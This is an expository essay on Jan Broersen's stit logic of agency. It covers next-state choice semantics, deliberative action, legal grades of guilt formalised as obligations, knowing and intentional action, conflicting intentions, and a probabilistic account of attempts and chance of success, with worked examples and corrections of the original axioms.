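# Jan Broersen's stit logic of intentional action, attempts and chance of success

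## How stit logic represents choice and action

Stit logic is a formal theory of agency. Its name abbreviates "seeing to it that", and its basic sentences have the form "agent a sees to it that φ", where φ can be any statement, such as "the room is warm" or "the bill is overdue". Philosophers developed it from the late 1980s to study how agents choose in a world whose future is open, and computer scientists later adopted it to reason about systems of several agents. Jan Broersen, professor of theoretical philosophy at Utrecht University, has extended it in a series of papers since 2008.

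Those papers are about how to state formally what an agent did, what it knew it was doing, what it meant to do and what it merely tried to do. Someone who slams a door and wakes a child may not have known that a child was asleep upstairs, or may have slammed the door to wake the child. Another person might slam the same door for the same purpose and fail to wake the child. Criminal law grades guilt by differences of this kind, and that grading prompted Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011). Formal accounts of knowing, intending and trying all depend on an account of doing, which stit logic provides.

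### Actions as results

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea of treating agency as an operator on sentences to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. The dominant modern view, due largely to Donald Davidson, treats an action as a kind of event. Belnap objects that this view gives little help with longer sentences that contain an action sentence, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast". A sentence can be negated and placed inside another sentence, but an event has no negation. Broersen needs to embed action sentences in this way because he puts "knows that" in front of "sees to it that".

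Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the stit form in 1988, as Perloff notes in *Stit and the language of agency* (1991). Under their operator, an agent sees to it that φ if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed that φ is true now, and φ could have been false now had the agent chosen otherwise. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, moved the choice to the present moment. Belnap, Perloff and Xu (2001), in *Facing the future*, brought the theory together in a book that also covers imperatives, norms and strategies.

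Computer science has a different tradition, dynamic logic, in which every action has a name, like a step in a program. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that its basic formula means there is a possible execution of the action π after which φ is true. Stit logic has no names for actions. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) describes it as identifying an action with its result, whereas dynamic logic covers both the result and the means. Stit logic can directly express "I see to it that the computer is on", but not the added detail "by pushing the power button".

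Stit logic does not name actions, and Broersen counts this as an advantage. In *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (2014), he argues that anyone who works with named actions must commit to some lowest level of description. In stit logic, a whole car journey, with all its small decisions, can count as one choice. Stit formulas also express that an agent actually makes a choice, while standard dynamic logic covers only what an action could lead to. However, stit logic has no direct way to express how an agent brought about a result, which matters wherever a rule forbids a particular method.

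### States, histories and choices

Broersen's version of stit logic is XSTIT, where the X stands for "next". Its models start from static states, which are points where agents choose and the future may branch. A history is a complete course of events, represented as a sequence of static states with no repetitions. succ(s, h) denotes the state that follows s on history h. Histories can branch but never merge, so two histories that share a state also share every state before it.

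Many histories can run through one static state. A static state s paired with one of its histories h is a dynamic state, ⟨s, h⟩, and formulas are true or false at dynamic states. The pair includes a history to determine which choices the agents make, since the static state determines only which choices they have.

The choices themselves come from a function E. For an agent ag, E(s, h, ag) is the set of next static states that ag leaves open by what it does in s on history h. The set contains only states that some history reaches from s, and it always includes the state that in fact comes next. The three operators then have these truth conditions:

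- □φ ("φ is settled") is true at ⟨s, h⟩ if φ is true at ⟨s, h′⟩ for every history h′ through s.
- Xφ ("next, φ") is true at ⟨s, h⟩ if φ is true at ⟨succ(s, h), h⟩.
- [ag xstit]φ ("ag sees to it that φ in the next state") is true at ⟨s, h⟩ if φ is true at ⟨s′, h′⟩ for every state s′ in E(s, h, ag) and every history h′ through s′.

The symbol ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ: φ is true on at least one history through the present state.

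Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, are in a dark room. Ada can light a candle or leave it, and Ben can switch on a lamp or leave it off. In a table where each cell is a possible next state, Ada's choices are the columns and Ben's are the rows. The labels on the choices are there to help the reader, since the model contains only the sets of states.

| | Ada lights the candle | Ada leaves the candle |
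|---|---|---|
| **Ben switches the lamp on** | s₁: lit | s₂: lit |
| **Ben leaves the lamp off** | s₃: lit | s₄: dark |

Let h₁ be a history that runs from the present state s into s₁, and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄. On h₃ Ada lights the candle, so E(s, h₃, Ada) = {s₁, s₃}. The room is lit in both states, so Ada's choice ensures that it is lit whatever Ben does, and [Ada xstit]lit is true at ⟨s, h₃⟩.

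On h₂ Ada leaves the candle and Ben switches on the lamp. The room is lit next, so X lit is true. But E(s, h₂, Ada) = {s₂, s₄}, and the room is dark in s₄, so [Ada xstit]lit is false. E(s, h₂, Ben) = {s₁, s₂}, and the room is lit in both states, so [Ben xstit]lit is true. On h₁, where both of them act, [Ada xstit]lit and [Ben xstit]lit are both true. The operator can express that each agent guaranteed the result, but not how to divide the credit between them.

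### The axioms

Some of the axioms hold for any operator of this general kind. An agent sees to φ and ψ together if and only if it sees to each. The axioms below are more specific to agency.

No agent can guarantee a contradiction: ¬[ag xstit]⊥, where ⊥ is a sentence that is always false. Every choice leaves open at least one next state, the one that actually follows, and no contradiction is true there.

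Every agent sees to whatever is settled about the next state: □Xφ → [ag xstit]φ. If φ will be true next on every history, it will be true in every state that Ada's choice leaves open. The axiom therefore implies that Ada sees to necessary truths, such as that two and two make four.

If an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is settled once the next state arrives ([ag xstit]φ → X□φ). An agent can separate one next state from another, but histories that run through the same next state can only be separated by later choices.

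The axiom that ties the agents together is independence of choices. For two agents it runs:

◇[ag₁ xstit]φ ∧ ◇[ag₂ xstit]ψ → ◇([ag₁ xstit]φ ∧ [ag₂ xstit]ψ)

If one agent has a choice that guarantees φ and another has a choice that guarantees ψ, they can make those choices at the same time, so the grid in the picture has no missing cells. Two agents can therefore never guarantee opposite outcomes. If Ada could guarantee light and Ben could guarantee darkness, some history would lead to a room both lit and dark. In the example, Ben has no choice that guarantees darkness because Ada has one that guarantees light.

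Broersen's 2014 definition of the models requires only that every choice of one agent overlap with every choice of another. This guarantees the independence axiom for two agents whose own choices do not overlap, but not for three. Suppose three people can each press a button, and the model contains only outcomes in which an even number of them press. Any two can press together but all three cannot, so the three-agent form of the axiom fails. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) excludes such a model by stating the overlap condition for separate groups of agents.

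Logicians disagree about whether independence is true. Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (2010) quotes both sides. Belnap held that simultaneous choices that constrained each other would be as exotic as the entangled particles of quantum mechanics. Brian Chellas, who gave a semantics for an early logic of agency in 1969, doubted the condition. Herzig and colleagues argue against it with an everyday example in which two people stand before a door too narrow for both, and each can get through only if the other holds back.

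The doorway case is a weaker objection to the independence axiom than it seems. If each person had a choice that guaranteed getting through at once, the axiom would imply that both could be in the doorway together. That is impossible, so neither has such a choice. Each can choose to walk at the door, and those choices are compatible, though the two people may collide. Herzig and colleagues similarly consider independence plausible for choosing or trying, but less plausible for actions that succeed. This defence of the axiom means that [ag xstit] fits far fewer everyday actions than "sees to it that" suggests.

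### Why results fall in the next state

In the older stit logics, a choice takes effect at the moment of choosing. Broersen moved the effect one step later, for technical and philosophical reasons given in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009). Broersen says that instantaneous stit with several agents is undecidable (no procedure settles for every formula whether it is valid) and has no finite set of axioms. Another reason is that computer scientists standardly let actions take effect in the next state, a motive that van Berkel and Lyon also report in *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019). Broersen's last reason is that acting involves effort or a process, which takes time.

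By 2010 Broersen's main reason for using next-state effects was that they suit the scenarios under study. The technical gain, previously the main reason, had become a welcome side effect. The logic does not fix how far apart two states are, so they can be as close as a case requires.

Broersen's logic has a complete axiom system, meaning that every formula true in all models can be proved from the axioms. Broersen achieved this by using only axioms of a certain syntactic form, known as Sahlqvist formulas, for which a general theorem guarantees completeness. He then had to show how to turn the theorem's abstract models into models with states and histories.

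*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) sets out Ming Xu's axioms for instantaneous stit with individual agents. Xu proved that the axioms are complete and the logic is decidable, and one independence axiom is enough when the number of agents is finite. Broersen's complaint about older stit can therefore apply only to richer languages, such as those with operators for groups. His 2009, 2010 and 2011 systems have group operators, so next-state effects are a real gain there. His 2014 system has only individual agents, so its case for next-state effects rests more on the other reasons.

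Broersen revised how his logic represents the step to the next state. In 2009 he defined "next, φ" as "all agents together see to it that φ". But what agents see to is settled in the next state, so under this definition everything true in the next state would be settled there. Agents could choose once, and after that no alternatives would remain open. The 2010 version made "next" a separate operator, X.

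### Could the agent have done otherwise?

The axiom for settled results implies that an agent sees to every settled fact, which attributes too much to the agent. In Broersen's example, someone throws a man off a high building, and the man survives by landing on a passer-by, who dies. The death is settled once the man is falling, so by the axiom he sees to it, although no court would call it his act.

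The remedy goes back to Horty and Belnap, who required that the result fail on some other history through the same moment. Broersen adapts it to next states:

[ag dxstit]φ = [ag xstit]φ ∧ ¬□Xφ

The deliberative stit operator, dstit, requires that the agent guarantees φ and that φ was not going to come about anyway. The falling man does not meet the second condition. Ada, who lights her candle, does meet it, because the room is dark on history h₄.

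The side condition mentions only the result, but it implies that the agent had another choice. If φ fails next on some history, the agent's choice on that history did not guarantee φ, so it differs from the choice the agent actually made. The condition does not imply that the agent could have prevented φ. Ada could have left the candle alone, but Ben might still have switched on the lamp. "Could have done otherwise" here means that the agent could have made a choice that did not guarantee φ, which is weaker than controlling whether φ occurs.

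The new operator has weaker logical properties, since an agent no longer sees to everything that follows from what it sees to. Ada deliberatively sees to it that the room is lit, but not that it is lit or dark, because that was already settled. Broersen mistakenly adds that an agent could deliberatively see to φ and to ψ without deliberatively seeing to φ and ψ together. If φ on its own was not settled, φ and ψ together were not settled either, so an agent that deliberatively sees to each also deliberatively sees to the conjunction.

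One agent also cannot make another act deliberatively. Suppose Ada could now see to it that Ben deliberatively sees to φ in the next state. It would then be settled in that state that Ben guarantees φ, so φ would be unavoidable there and Ben's act would not be deliberative. Ada can still bring about a state in which Ben has no alternative to φ.

### Choices that never fail

[ag xstit]φ implies Xφ, so anything an agent sees to does happen. Broersen calls it a shortcoming of stit theory that choices always succeed. He adds that dynamic logic does not solve the problem, because it also lacks an account of how actions fail.

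Now suppose Ben can also leave the lamp off and blow out any candle. Lighting the candle no longer guarantees light, so [Ada xstit]lit is false when Ada strikes the match, just as it is when she sits still. If Ben blows the candle out, she has tried to light the room and failed, but XSTIT cannot express that she tried.

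## Doing, knowingly doing and intentionally doing

American criminal law grades offences by the offender's state of mind. Broersen lists five grades, from most to least culpable:

- Purposefully: the agent aims at the result.
- Knowingly: the agent is certain that the conduct will lead to the result.
- Recklessly: the agent is aware of the circumstances and does what a law-abiding person would not do. Broersen reads this as knowingly risking an unlawful result.
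- Negligently: the agent is unaware of the consequences, but a reasonable person would have been aware of them.
- Strict liability: the agent's state of mind is irrelevant.

Fewer excuses work at each step down the list. "I meant no harm" is a defence against a charge of acting purposefully, but not against one of acting knowingly. "I was not sure it would happen" is not a defence against a charge of recklessness. Broersen infers that prohibitions get stronger down the list, with strict liability the strongest. In his paper on mens rea, the "guilty mind" that the law requires besides the act, he formalises the four lower grades.

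### Grades of guilt as kinds of obligation

The formulas need two additions to XSTIT. The operator [ag kno] means "ag knows that", so [ag kno][ag xstit]φ means that ag knowingly sees to it that φ. The violation constant, Viol, is a special proposition that marks the states in which someone has broken a norm. An obligation then says that an agent who falls short in a certain way sees to a violation. If φ is the lawful result, Broersen gives these formulas for two of the grades:

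- Recklessly: □(¬[ag kno][ag xstit]φ → [ag xstit]Viol)
- Knowingly: □([ag kno][ag xstit]¬φ → [ag xstit]Viol)

Under the recklessness formula, an agent commits a violation unless it knowingly guarantees φ, while under the formula for "knowingly" it does so only if it knowingly guarantees the opposite of φ. Strict liability requires only that the agent does not guarantee φ (¬[ag xstit]φ), whatever it knows. Broersen uses the same formula for negligence because the agent's own knowledge is no defence there either, but this leaves out the reasonable-person standard. He also finds a grade between "recklessly" and "knowingly" that the law does not list, in which the agent knows that its choice does not guarantee φ ([ag kno]¬[ag xstit]φ).

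In one of Broersen's examples, a train passenger unknowingly carries a dangerous disease and infects someone by sitting next to them. Let φ be "the neighbour does not catch the disease from the passenger". The table shows which obligations the passenger violates by sitting down, depending on the passenger's health and knowledge.

| Passenger | Strict liability | Recklessly | Intermediate grade | Knowingly |
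|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious, knows infection is certain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contagious, knows infection is possible but not certain | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Contagious, unaware of it | yes | yes | no | no |
| Healthy, but unsure of it | no | yes | no | no |

The recklessness column does not fit the law. The unaware passenger violates the obligation, although recklessness requires awareness. The healthy passenger also violates it, despite satisfying even strict liability. The recklessness formula is therefore more demanding than strict liability, which reverses Broersen's ranking.

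The intermediate formula restores the ranking. It also fits Broersen's description of a reckless agent, who acts knowing that the act does not exclude an unlawful outcome. But under this formula, a passenger who merely suspects that they are infected is not reckless. That passenger cannot rule out being healthy, and so does not know that sitting down is a risk. A knowledge operator alone cannot distinguish someone who suspects a danger from someone who has never thought of it.

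None of these formulas requires the agent to know the law. Broersen makes ignorance of the law an excuse by replacing [ag xstit]Viol with [ag kno][ag xstit]Viol, so that only an agent who knowingly brings about a violation is liable.

### What it takes to act knowingly

The formula [ag kno]φ is true at a dynamic state if φ is true at every dynamic state that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Many logics of knowledge apply this idea to static states, where agents can only be uncertain about their situation. A dynamic state includes a history, so in Broersen's logic an agent can also be uncertain about what it is doing. Someone who slams a door in a strange house knows that this makes a noise, but cannot tell whether a child is asleep upstairs. If one is, the person knowingly makes a noise and unknowingly wakes the child. Broersen remarks that agents do far more things unknowingly than knowingly,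 for instance when they send an email.

The order of ◇ and [ag kno] matters. ◇[ag kno][ag xstit]φ means that the agent can knowingly bring about φ, while [ag kno]◇[ag xstit]φ means only that the agent knows that one of its choices would bring about φ. For example, someone facing a locked safe may know that some combination will open it without knowing which one. Broersen proposes an axiom under which the first formula implies the second, but not the reverse.

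Meyer and colleagues give three more axioms that connect knowledge and action. One says that agents are ignorant of each other's simultaneous choices:

[ag₁ kno][ag₂ xstit]φ → [ag₁ kno]□[ag₂ xstit]φ

Ada can know that Ben sees to something only if she knows that it is settled, so she cannot know that he is switching the lamp on while he is still free to leave it off.

Another axiom limits what an agent can know about the next state to what it knowingly sees to itself:

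[ag kno]Xφ → [ag kno][ag xstit]φ

If Ada leaves the candle and Ben switches on the lamp, the room will be lit, but Ada does not know this in advance. She would know it if she knowingly lit the candle. The axiom is compatible with her knowing that the sun will rise, because in XSTIT agents see to everything that is settled. The deliberative operator excludes settled results, and Broersen notes that the axiom fails for it. People do claim to know what others will freely do, such as that a colleague will come to a meeting. Under this axiom they can only believe this, however reliable the colleague is.

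The last of the three axioms says that agents know the effects of what they knowingly did:

[ag kno][ag xstit]φ → [ag xstit][ag kno]φ

If Ada knowingly lights the room, she also ensures that she will know it is lit. Broersen's mens rea paper has a version of this principle that looks weaker because it requires only that she will know it. The two versions are equivalent given the previous axiom. Ada knows what she is knowingly doing, so under the weaker version she knows now that she will know the room is lit. She sees to whatever she knows about the next state, so she also ensures that she will have this knowledge.

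Broersen proposes this axiom only for idealised agents who do not forget, and even for them it has exceptions. For example, someone who takes an instant sleeping drug knowingly sees to it that she is asleep, but once asleep she does not know that she is.

Whether an act is deliberate also depends on what the agent knows. The infected passenger could have sat elsewhere, so the infection satisfies the deliberative stit operator, but Broersen denies that the passenger spread the disease deliberately. He therefore proposes stricter definitions that require the agent to act knowingly, and either to know that the result was not settled or at least to consider this possible.

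### The intentional level

Broersen first treated the grade "purposefully" in the 2011 paper *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action*, which examines the two highest grades. The paper distinguishes an objective level, the choices an agent in fact exercises; a subjective level, the choices it knows or believes it is exercising; and an intentional level, the choices it exercises intentionally. Suppose someone slams a door to startle a flatmate, knowing that this will also shake a picture on the wall. The slam also wakes a child the person didn't know was there. Objectively, the person sees to all three results. Only startling the flatmate and shaking the picture belong to the subjective level, and only startling the flatmate belongs to the intentional level.

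The formula [ag int][ag xstit]φ can express that ag intentionally sees to it that φ, by analogy with knowingly doing. In the simplest semantics, a model includes a set of dynamic states that fit what the agent intends, and the formula is true if the agent sees to it that φ in all of them. The relations between doing, knowingly doing and intentionally doing then depend on how these states overlap with those the agent cannot rule out.

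If every state that the agent cannot rule out fits its intention, whatever it does intentionally it also does knowingly:

[ag int][ag xstit]φ → [ag kno][ag xstit]φ

This matches the order of the legal grades. It also agrees with a classification that Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, takes from Broersen's work, in which an agent with "motivational responsibility" for a result has caused it both knowingly and intentionally. A marksman who takes a long shot counts against the axiom, because he may hit the target intentionally without having known that he would. Since only truths can be known, the axiom also implies that nobody intentionally sees to something and fails.

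The converse axiom would make agents intend everything they knowingly do:

[ag kno][ag xstit]φ → [ag int][ag xstit]φ

Under the axiom, everyone who acts knowingly also acts purposefully. Someone who knows the consequences of an action and goes ahead has accepted them, which supports the axiom, but they may not have aimed at them.

### The side effect problem

A patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth repaired, knowing that it will hurt. She knowingly sees to both the repair and the pain, but intends only the repair. The converse axiom, that agents intentionally do whatever they knowingly do, would make her intend the pain as well. She would also intend the pain under a rule that anyone who intends one result and knows that it brings another intends both.

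Broersen treats the problem as one about how knowingly doing and intentionally doing interact. With separate operators, the patient's case is consistent as long as the logic contains neither of these principles. In the simple semantics, the repair is painless in some of the states that fit her intention. She knows that none of these states will come about, but they would give her what she wants. All the states she considers possible can still fit her intention, so the logic can keep the axiom that intentionally doing something implies knowingly doing it.

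Ordinary language does not follow this division consistently. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman pursues profit without caring about the environment, and the environment is harmed. 82% of people said that he harmed it intentionally, but answers changed when the side effect was beneficial. This is evidence about how people use the word "intentionally" more than about aims, which are what the legal grade "purposefully" concerns.

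The problem can also come back through the truth condition for intention. For Ramírez Abarca, an intention is a set of dynamic states that the agent could not rule out before choosing. An agent intends φ if φ is true throughout at least one of the agent's intentions. Suppose the patient knows in advance that no choice leads to a painless repair. Every intention that contains only repairs then contains only painful ones, so she intends the pain. If she could have had an anaesthetic but declined it, one of her intentions can contain both painful and painless repairs, and she need not intend the pain. These verdicts seem the wrong way round, since the patient who had no painless option is the one who intends the pain.

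In more recent work on the problem, *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that intending one result should not imply intending an equivalent one, whether the equivalence is logical, necessary or merely known. For example, someone may intend to draw a triangle with equal sides without thinking about its angles, even though a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles. Semantics that represent an intention simply as a set of possible states cannot distinguish intending equal sides from intending equal angles.

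### Intention as a standing state of mind

Earlier logics dealt mostly with intentions that an agent holds over time. The most influential, by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, appeared in 1990. As Meyer and colleagues present it, an agent intends φ if three conditions hold:

- It prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now.
- It will keep this goal until it believes φ to be true or out of reach.
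- It believes that it can achieve φ by an action of its own.

A patient who has booked a dental appointment for next month meets these conditions today, though she is doing nothing about her tooth. In Broersen's analysis, she doesn't do anything intentionally until she exercises a choice.

Cohen and Levesque also faced the side effect problem. In their logic, the states an agent prefers are always among those it believes possible, so an agent prefers whatever it believes. Their definition of intention still blocks the step from "I intend to go to the dentist" and "going to the dentist means pain" to "I intend to have pain", but partly because the belief concerns only the present. Suppose the patient believes, from now until the treatment, that it will hurt whenever it happens and that she is not yet in pain. If she goes through with it, the pain meets all the conditions above, so she intends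 it.

Semmling and Wansing brought intention into stit logic in *From BDI and stit to bdi-stit logic* (2008), where BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Their models list the propositions each agent believes, desires and intends at each dynamic state, so an agent can have conflicting desires. An agent that intends φ also intends "φ or ψ", but it need not intend everything it believes will follow from φ, so the patient need not intend the pain.

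Semmling and Wansing differ from Broersen mainly in how they treat combinations of operators. They can write that an agent intends that it sees to φ, but Meyer and colleagues observe that Semmling and Wansing do not study how the attitudes interact with the stit operator. Broersen reads such combinations as descriptions of how the agent acts, and he mainly studies the axioms about their interaction.

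### Must intentions be consistent?

In bdi-stit, no agent intends both φ and ¬φ. Meyer and colleagues point out that three intentions can still conflict. An agent may intend to visit her aunt, to bring flowers if she does, and to bring no flowers. Any two of these intentions are compatible, but the three together are not. Ramírez Abarca excludes such cases by requiring any finite number of an agent's intentions to be jointly possible.

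Duijf, Broersen and Meyer (2018), in *Conflicting intentions*, argue that consistency is the wrong requirement when agents choose under uncertainty. In their example, Britney can decline a gamble and get nothing, or take it and win either a doughnut or a cookie, but never both. She intends to get the doughnut and intends to get the cookie. These intentions are inconsistent, but she has to gamble to fulfil either one, so they guide her choice without conflict.

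In their opposite case, Ann has one dollar. She can buy broccoli, buy cauliflower, or stake the dollar on a gamble that wins both or nothing. She intends to get broccoli, to get cauliflower and to get both. These intentions are consistent, since she might win the gamble. But no choice serves all three, because only buying broccoli guarantees broccoli, only buying cauliflower guarantees cauliflower, and only the gamble could get her both.

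Duijf and colleagues instead propose "practical consistency", which requires at least one available action to be optimal for every one of the agent's intentions. An action is optimal for an intention if it guarantees the intended result or, when no available action guarantees it, if it might bring it about. Britney meets this requirement, but Ann doesn't.

One may object that nobody can intend to win a gamble, and that Britney merely hopes for each prize. Duijf and colleagues reply that the objector would have to reject every similar case of choice under uncertainty. This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it does not show that Britney has intentions rather than desires, since she would also have reason to gamble if she merely desired both prizes.

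The dispute does not affect a consistency axiom for intentionally doing. Duijf and colleagues prove that practical consistency and ordinary joint consistency coincide when each intention is possible and concerns only the agent's own actions. Intentions of the form "I see to it that φ" concern only the agent's own actions, because whether an agent sees to φ depends only on its choice. Britney has no choice that guarantees a doughnut, so she cannot intentionally see to it that she gets one. Her example therefore challenges an axiom against intending both φ and ¬φ as results, but not an axiom against intentionally seeing to both.

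### When an intentional action fails

Broersen's 2011 paper accounts for unsuccessful action by weakening the agent's attitude from knowledge to belief, written [ag bel]. Knowledge implies truth, so [ag kno][ag xstit]φ implies that φ comes about, whereas [ag bel][ag xstit]φ does not. Suppose Ada strikes a match, convinced that she is lighting the room, and Ben blows out the candle. Then [Ada bel][Ada xstit]lit is true, but [Ada xstit]lit is false. If intentionally doing requires only the belief that one is seeing to the result, Ada can act with the intention of lighting the room and fail.

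This covers agents who are mistaken about what their choice guarantees. It does not cover Ada if she knows that Ben might blow out the candle and strikes the match anyway, or the marksman who takes a long shot. Both are trying to achieve a result that they don't believe their choice guarantees. Broersen briefly considers attempts as a further weakening, and his probabilistic logic replaces the belief in a guarantee with a chance of success.

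## Chance of success and the definition of an attempt

Broersen explains how an action can fail with the example of someone who pushes at a door, not knowing that a person on the other side is holding it shut. The agent cannot be mistaken about its own choice but can be mistaken about the other person's, and what happens depends on both. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, likewise argue that a logic can separate choosing, acting and failing only if it includes the agent's subjective viewpoint. In the probabilistic logic, that viewpoint consists of the probabilities an agent assigns to others' simultaneous choices. One of these others can be "nature", which can stand for events such as a gust of wind.

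### From beliefs to a chance of success

A function B represents these beliefs. B(s, ag, ag′, Ch) is the probability that agent ag assigns, in state s, to agent ag′ making choice Ch. Every choice available to another agent gets a probability above 0, and these probabilities add up to 1. An agent gives probability 1 to whichever choice it makes because, Broersen argues, nobody regards their own free choice as a matter of chance. The 2011 paper on attempts also required the probabilities of an agent's own choices to add up to 1, which is impossible if an agent has two choices and gives each of them probability 1. The 2014 chapter limits that requirement to other agents.

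Three steps lead from these beliefs to a chance of success:

1. The probability of a next state is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, one for each agent.
2. A next state counts as a success for φ if the agent's choice leaves it open and φ is true there on every history.
3. The chance of success, CoS(s, h, ag, φ), is the sum of the probabilities of all the successes.

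The new operator [ag xstit≥c]φ is true at ⟨s, h⟩ if CoS(s, h, ag, φ) is at least c. It means ag makes a choice it believes has a chance of at least c of resulting in φ.

Broersen's 2014 chapter illustrates this with two agents and an abstract result φ. The table uses the same numbers and adds a story in which Ada and Ben are on opposite sides of a door. The probabilities represent Ada's beliefs about Ben.

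| | Ada shoves the door | Ada nudges the door |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben braces it (0.6)** | shut | shut |
| **Ben stands clear (0.3)** | open | open |
| **Ben leans on it (0.1)** | open | shut |

If Ada shoves, the door opens in the last two rows, so her chance of opening it is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If she nudges, it opens only in the middle row, so her chance is 0.3. The formula [Ada xstit≥0.4]open is therefore true when she shoves and false when she nudges. If she shoves, it is true even when Ben is bracing the door, because her chance depends on what she believes about him. One agent can have a 0.9 chance of bringing about a result while another has a 0.9 chance of bringing about the opposite, since each chance depends on that agent's own beliefs about the other.

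Ordinary stit is the case c = 1. Ada gives a nonzero probability to everything Ben can do, so her chance of success is 1 only if she succeeds whatever he does, which is what [Ada xstit]φ requires. No agent in this logic can therefore be wrongly certain of success. In Broersen's paper on intentional action, Ada could strike a match in the false belief that she was guaranteeing light. The probabilistic logic rules out that belief, because she can give Ben's interference a tiny probability, such as one in a million, but not zero. It does cover the marksman's long shot, which the earlier account left out.

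The axiom Min lets an agent move from a higher bound to a lower one:

[ag xstit≥c]φ → [ag xstit≥k]φ, for c ≥ k

A chance of at least 0.4 is also a chance of at least 0.3. The 2011 paper reverses the condition for this inference, printing it as c ≤ k, so Ada's chance of 0.3 would imply a chance of at least 0.9. The 2014 chapter corrects this.

The axiom Add gives a lower bound on the chance that a choice results in both φ and ψ. If the chance of φ is at least c, the chance of ψ is at least k, and c + k > 1, then the chance of both is at least c + k − 1.

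Suppose a choice gives φ a chance of at least 0.9 and ψ a chance of at least 0.8. Then the chance that φ fails is at most 0.1, and the chance that ψ fails is at most 0.2. The chance that at least one fails is at most 0.3, so the chance that both come about is at least 0.7. When both bounds are 1, Add becomes the ordinary axiom that an agent who sees to φ and to ψ sees to both.

Broersen states that his axioms for the operator with bounds are sound (true in every model) and reduce to the complete axioms of XSTIT when every bound is 1. In *Probabilistic stit logic and its decomposition* (2013), he separates the stit part of the logic from a logic of graded belief.

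### Attempts as choices with the best chance

An attempt needs more than some chance of success. If a choice has a chance p of making "the door is open" true, it has a chance 1 − p of making it false. If any chance between 0 and 1 were enough, Ada's shove would be an attempt both to open the door and to keep it shut. Requiring a minimum chance would not help, because someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win although the chance is tiny. Broersen concludes that "attempt" is a comparative notion, and that an agent attempts a result only if the agent takes the best available choice for that result.

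His attempt operator, [ag xatt]φ, is true at ⟨s, h⟩ if two conditions hold:

- No choice available to ag in s has a higher chance of success for φ than the one ag makes on h.
- At least one choice available to ag in s has a lower chance.

The second condition resembles the side condition of the deliberative stit operator. Without it, every choice would be an attempt at every settled result.

Ada's shove is an attempt to open the door, because shoving gives her a 0.4 chance of opening it and nudging gives only 0.3. If Ben braces the door, her attempt fails, and [Ada xatt]open ∧ X¬open is true. If she nudges the door and Ben stands clear, it opens although she didn't attempt to open it, so Xopen ∧ ¬[Ada xatt]open is true.

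The axiom Sure-Att connects attempts with guarantees:

[ag xstit]φ ∧ ◇¬[ag xstit]φ → [ag xatt]φ

An agent that guarantees φ has a chance of success of 1, the highest possible, and any choice that does not guarantee φ has a lower chance. If the agent has such a choice, φ was not settled. The condition on the left is therefore equivalent to deliberatively seeing to φ, and an agent attempts everything it deliberatively sees to.

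Attempts also satisfy a form of independence. If Ada can attempt φ and Ben can attempt ψ, they can make both attempts at the same time, even if φ and ψ are opposites. For instance, both people at the narrow doorway can attempt to get through at once.

### Attempting a result and its opposite

Under axiom D, no choice is an attempt at both φ and ¬φ:

[ag xatt]¬φ → ¬[ag xatt]φ

Broersen argues that φ and ¬φ have complementary chances. If these chances always add up to 1, the choice with the highest chance of ¬φ has the lowest chance of φ. A choice that was an attempt at both would therefore have both the highest and the lowest chance of φ. Every choice would then have the same chance of φ, which the second condition for attempts excludes.

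The chances of success for φ and ¬φ do not always add up to 1, because a next state counts as a success for φ only if φ is true there on every history through that state. "The door is open" is either true on all of these histories or false on all of them. But a statement about a later state can be true on some and false on others, in which case the next state counts for neither φ nor ¬φ.

This produces a counterexample to D. Suppose Ada can either have a coin tossed now to decide who gets the last concert ticket or wait. Let p be "Ada has the ticket", and let φ be Xp.

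| | Ada has the coin tossed | Ada waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads (0.5)** | Xp settled true | Xp still open |
| **Tails (0.5)** | Xp settled false | Xp still open |

Having the coin tossed gives Xp and ¬Xp a chance of 0.5 each, while waiting gives each a chance of 0. The toss is the best choice for each and has a worse alternative, so by having the coin tossed Ada attempts to get the ticket and also attempts not to get it. Axiom D is therefore not valid for the whole language, contrary to what the 2011 paper and the 2014 chapter state.

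D does hold when the truth of φ depends only on the static state. That includes every statement without modal operators, and Broersen's examples are of this kind.

The rule for counting successes also makes it hard to represent attempts to influence other people. Suppose Ada urges Ben to resign, and in the next state he is still free to decide. No next state then settles that he resigns, so her chance of success is 0 whatever she does, and the logic cannot describe her as attempting to persuade him. If the whole conversation is instead treated as a single step, Ben's decision is simultaneous with Ada's choice. Her beliefs about his choices are the same whichever choice she makes, so urging him still cannot make his resignation more likely. To represent persuasion, the logic would need the probabilities of later choices to depend on earlier choices.

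### Side effects and second-best means

The definition does not refer to what the agent wants. If shoving the door is sure to make a noise and nudging it is not, Ada attempts to make a noise when she shoves it, even if she would much rather be quiet. Sure-Att implies that the dental patient who could have stayed at home attempts to have pain. The contagious train passenger who is sure to infect a neighbour attempts to do so, even without knowing about the disease, because the function B covers only the choices of others, not the agent's ignorance of its own condition.

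The 2014 chapter contains a partial reply. Broersen describes the chances as an outer constraint on what the agent is determined to do. If an agent takes a choice with a chance of 0.8 when it could have taken one with a much lower chance, a preference for the result would explain this. But to deduce that the result is the agent's aim would be "jumping to conclusions". (Broersen writes the second fact as ◇[ag xstit≥0.1]p, which is too weak, since by Min it already follows from the chance of 0.8. A formula such as ◇¬[ag xstit≥0.2]p would express it.)

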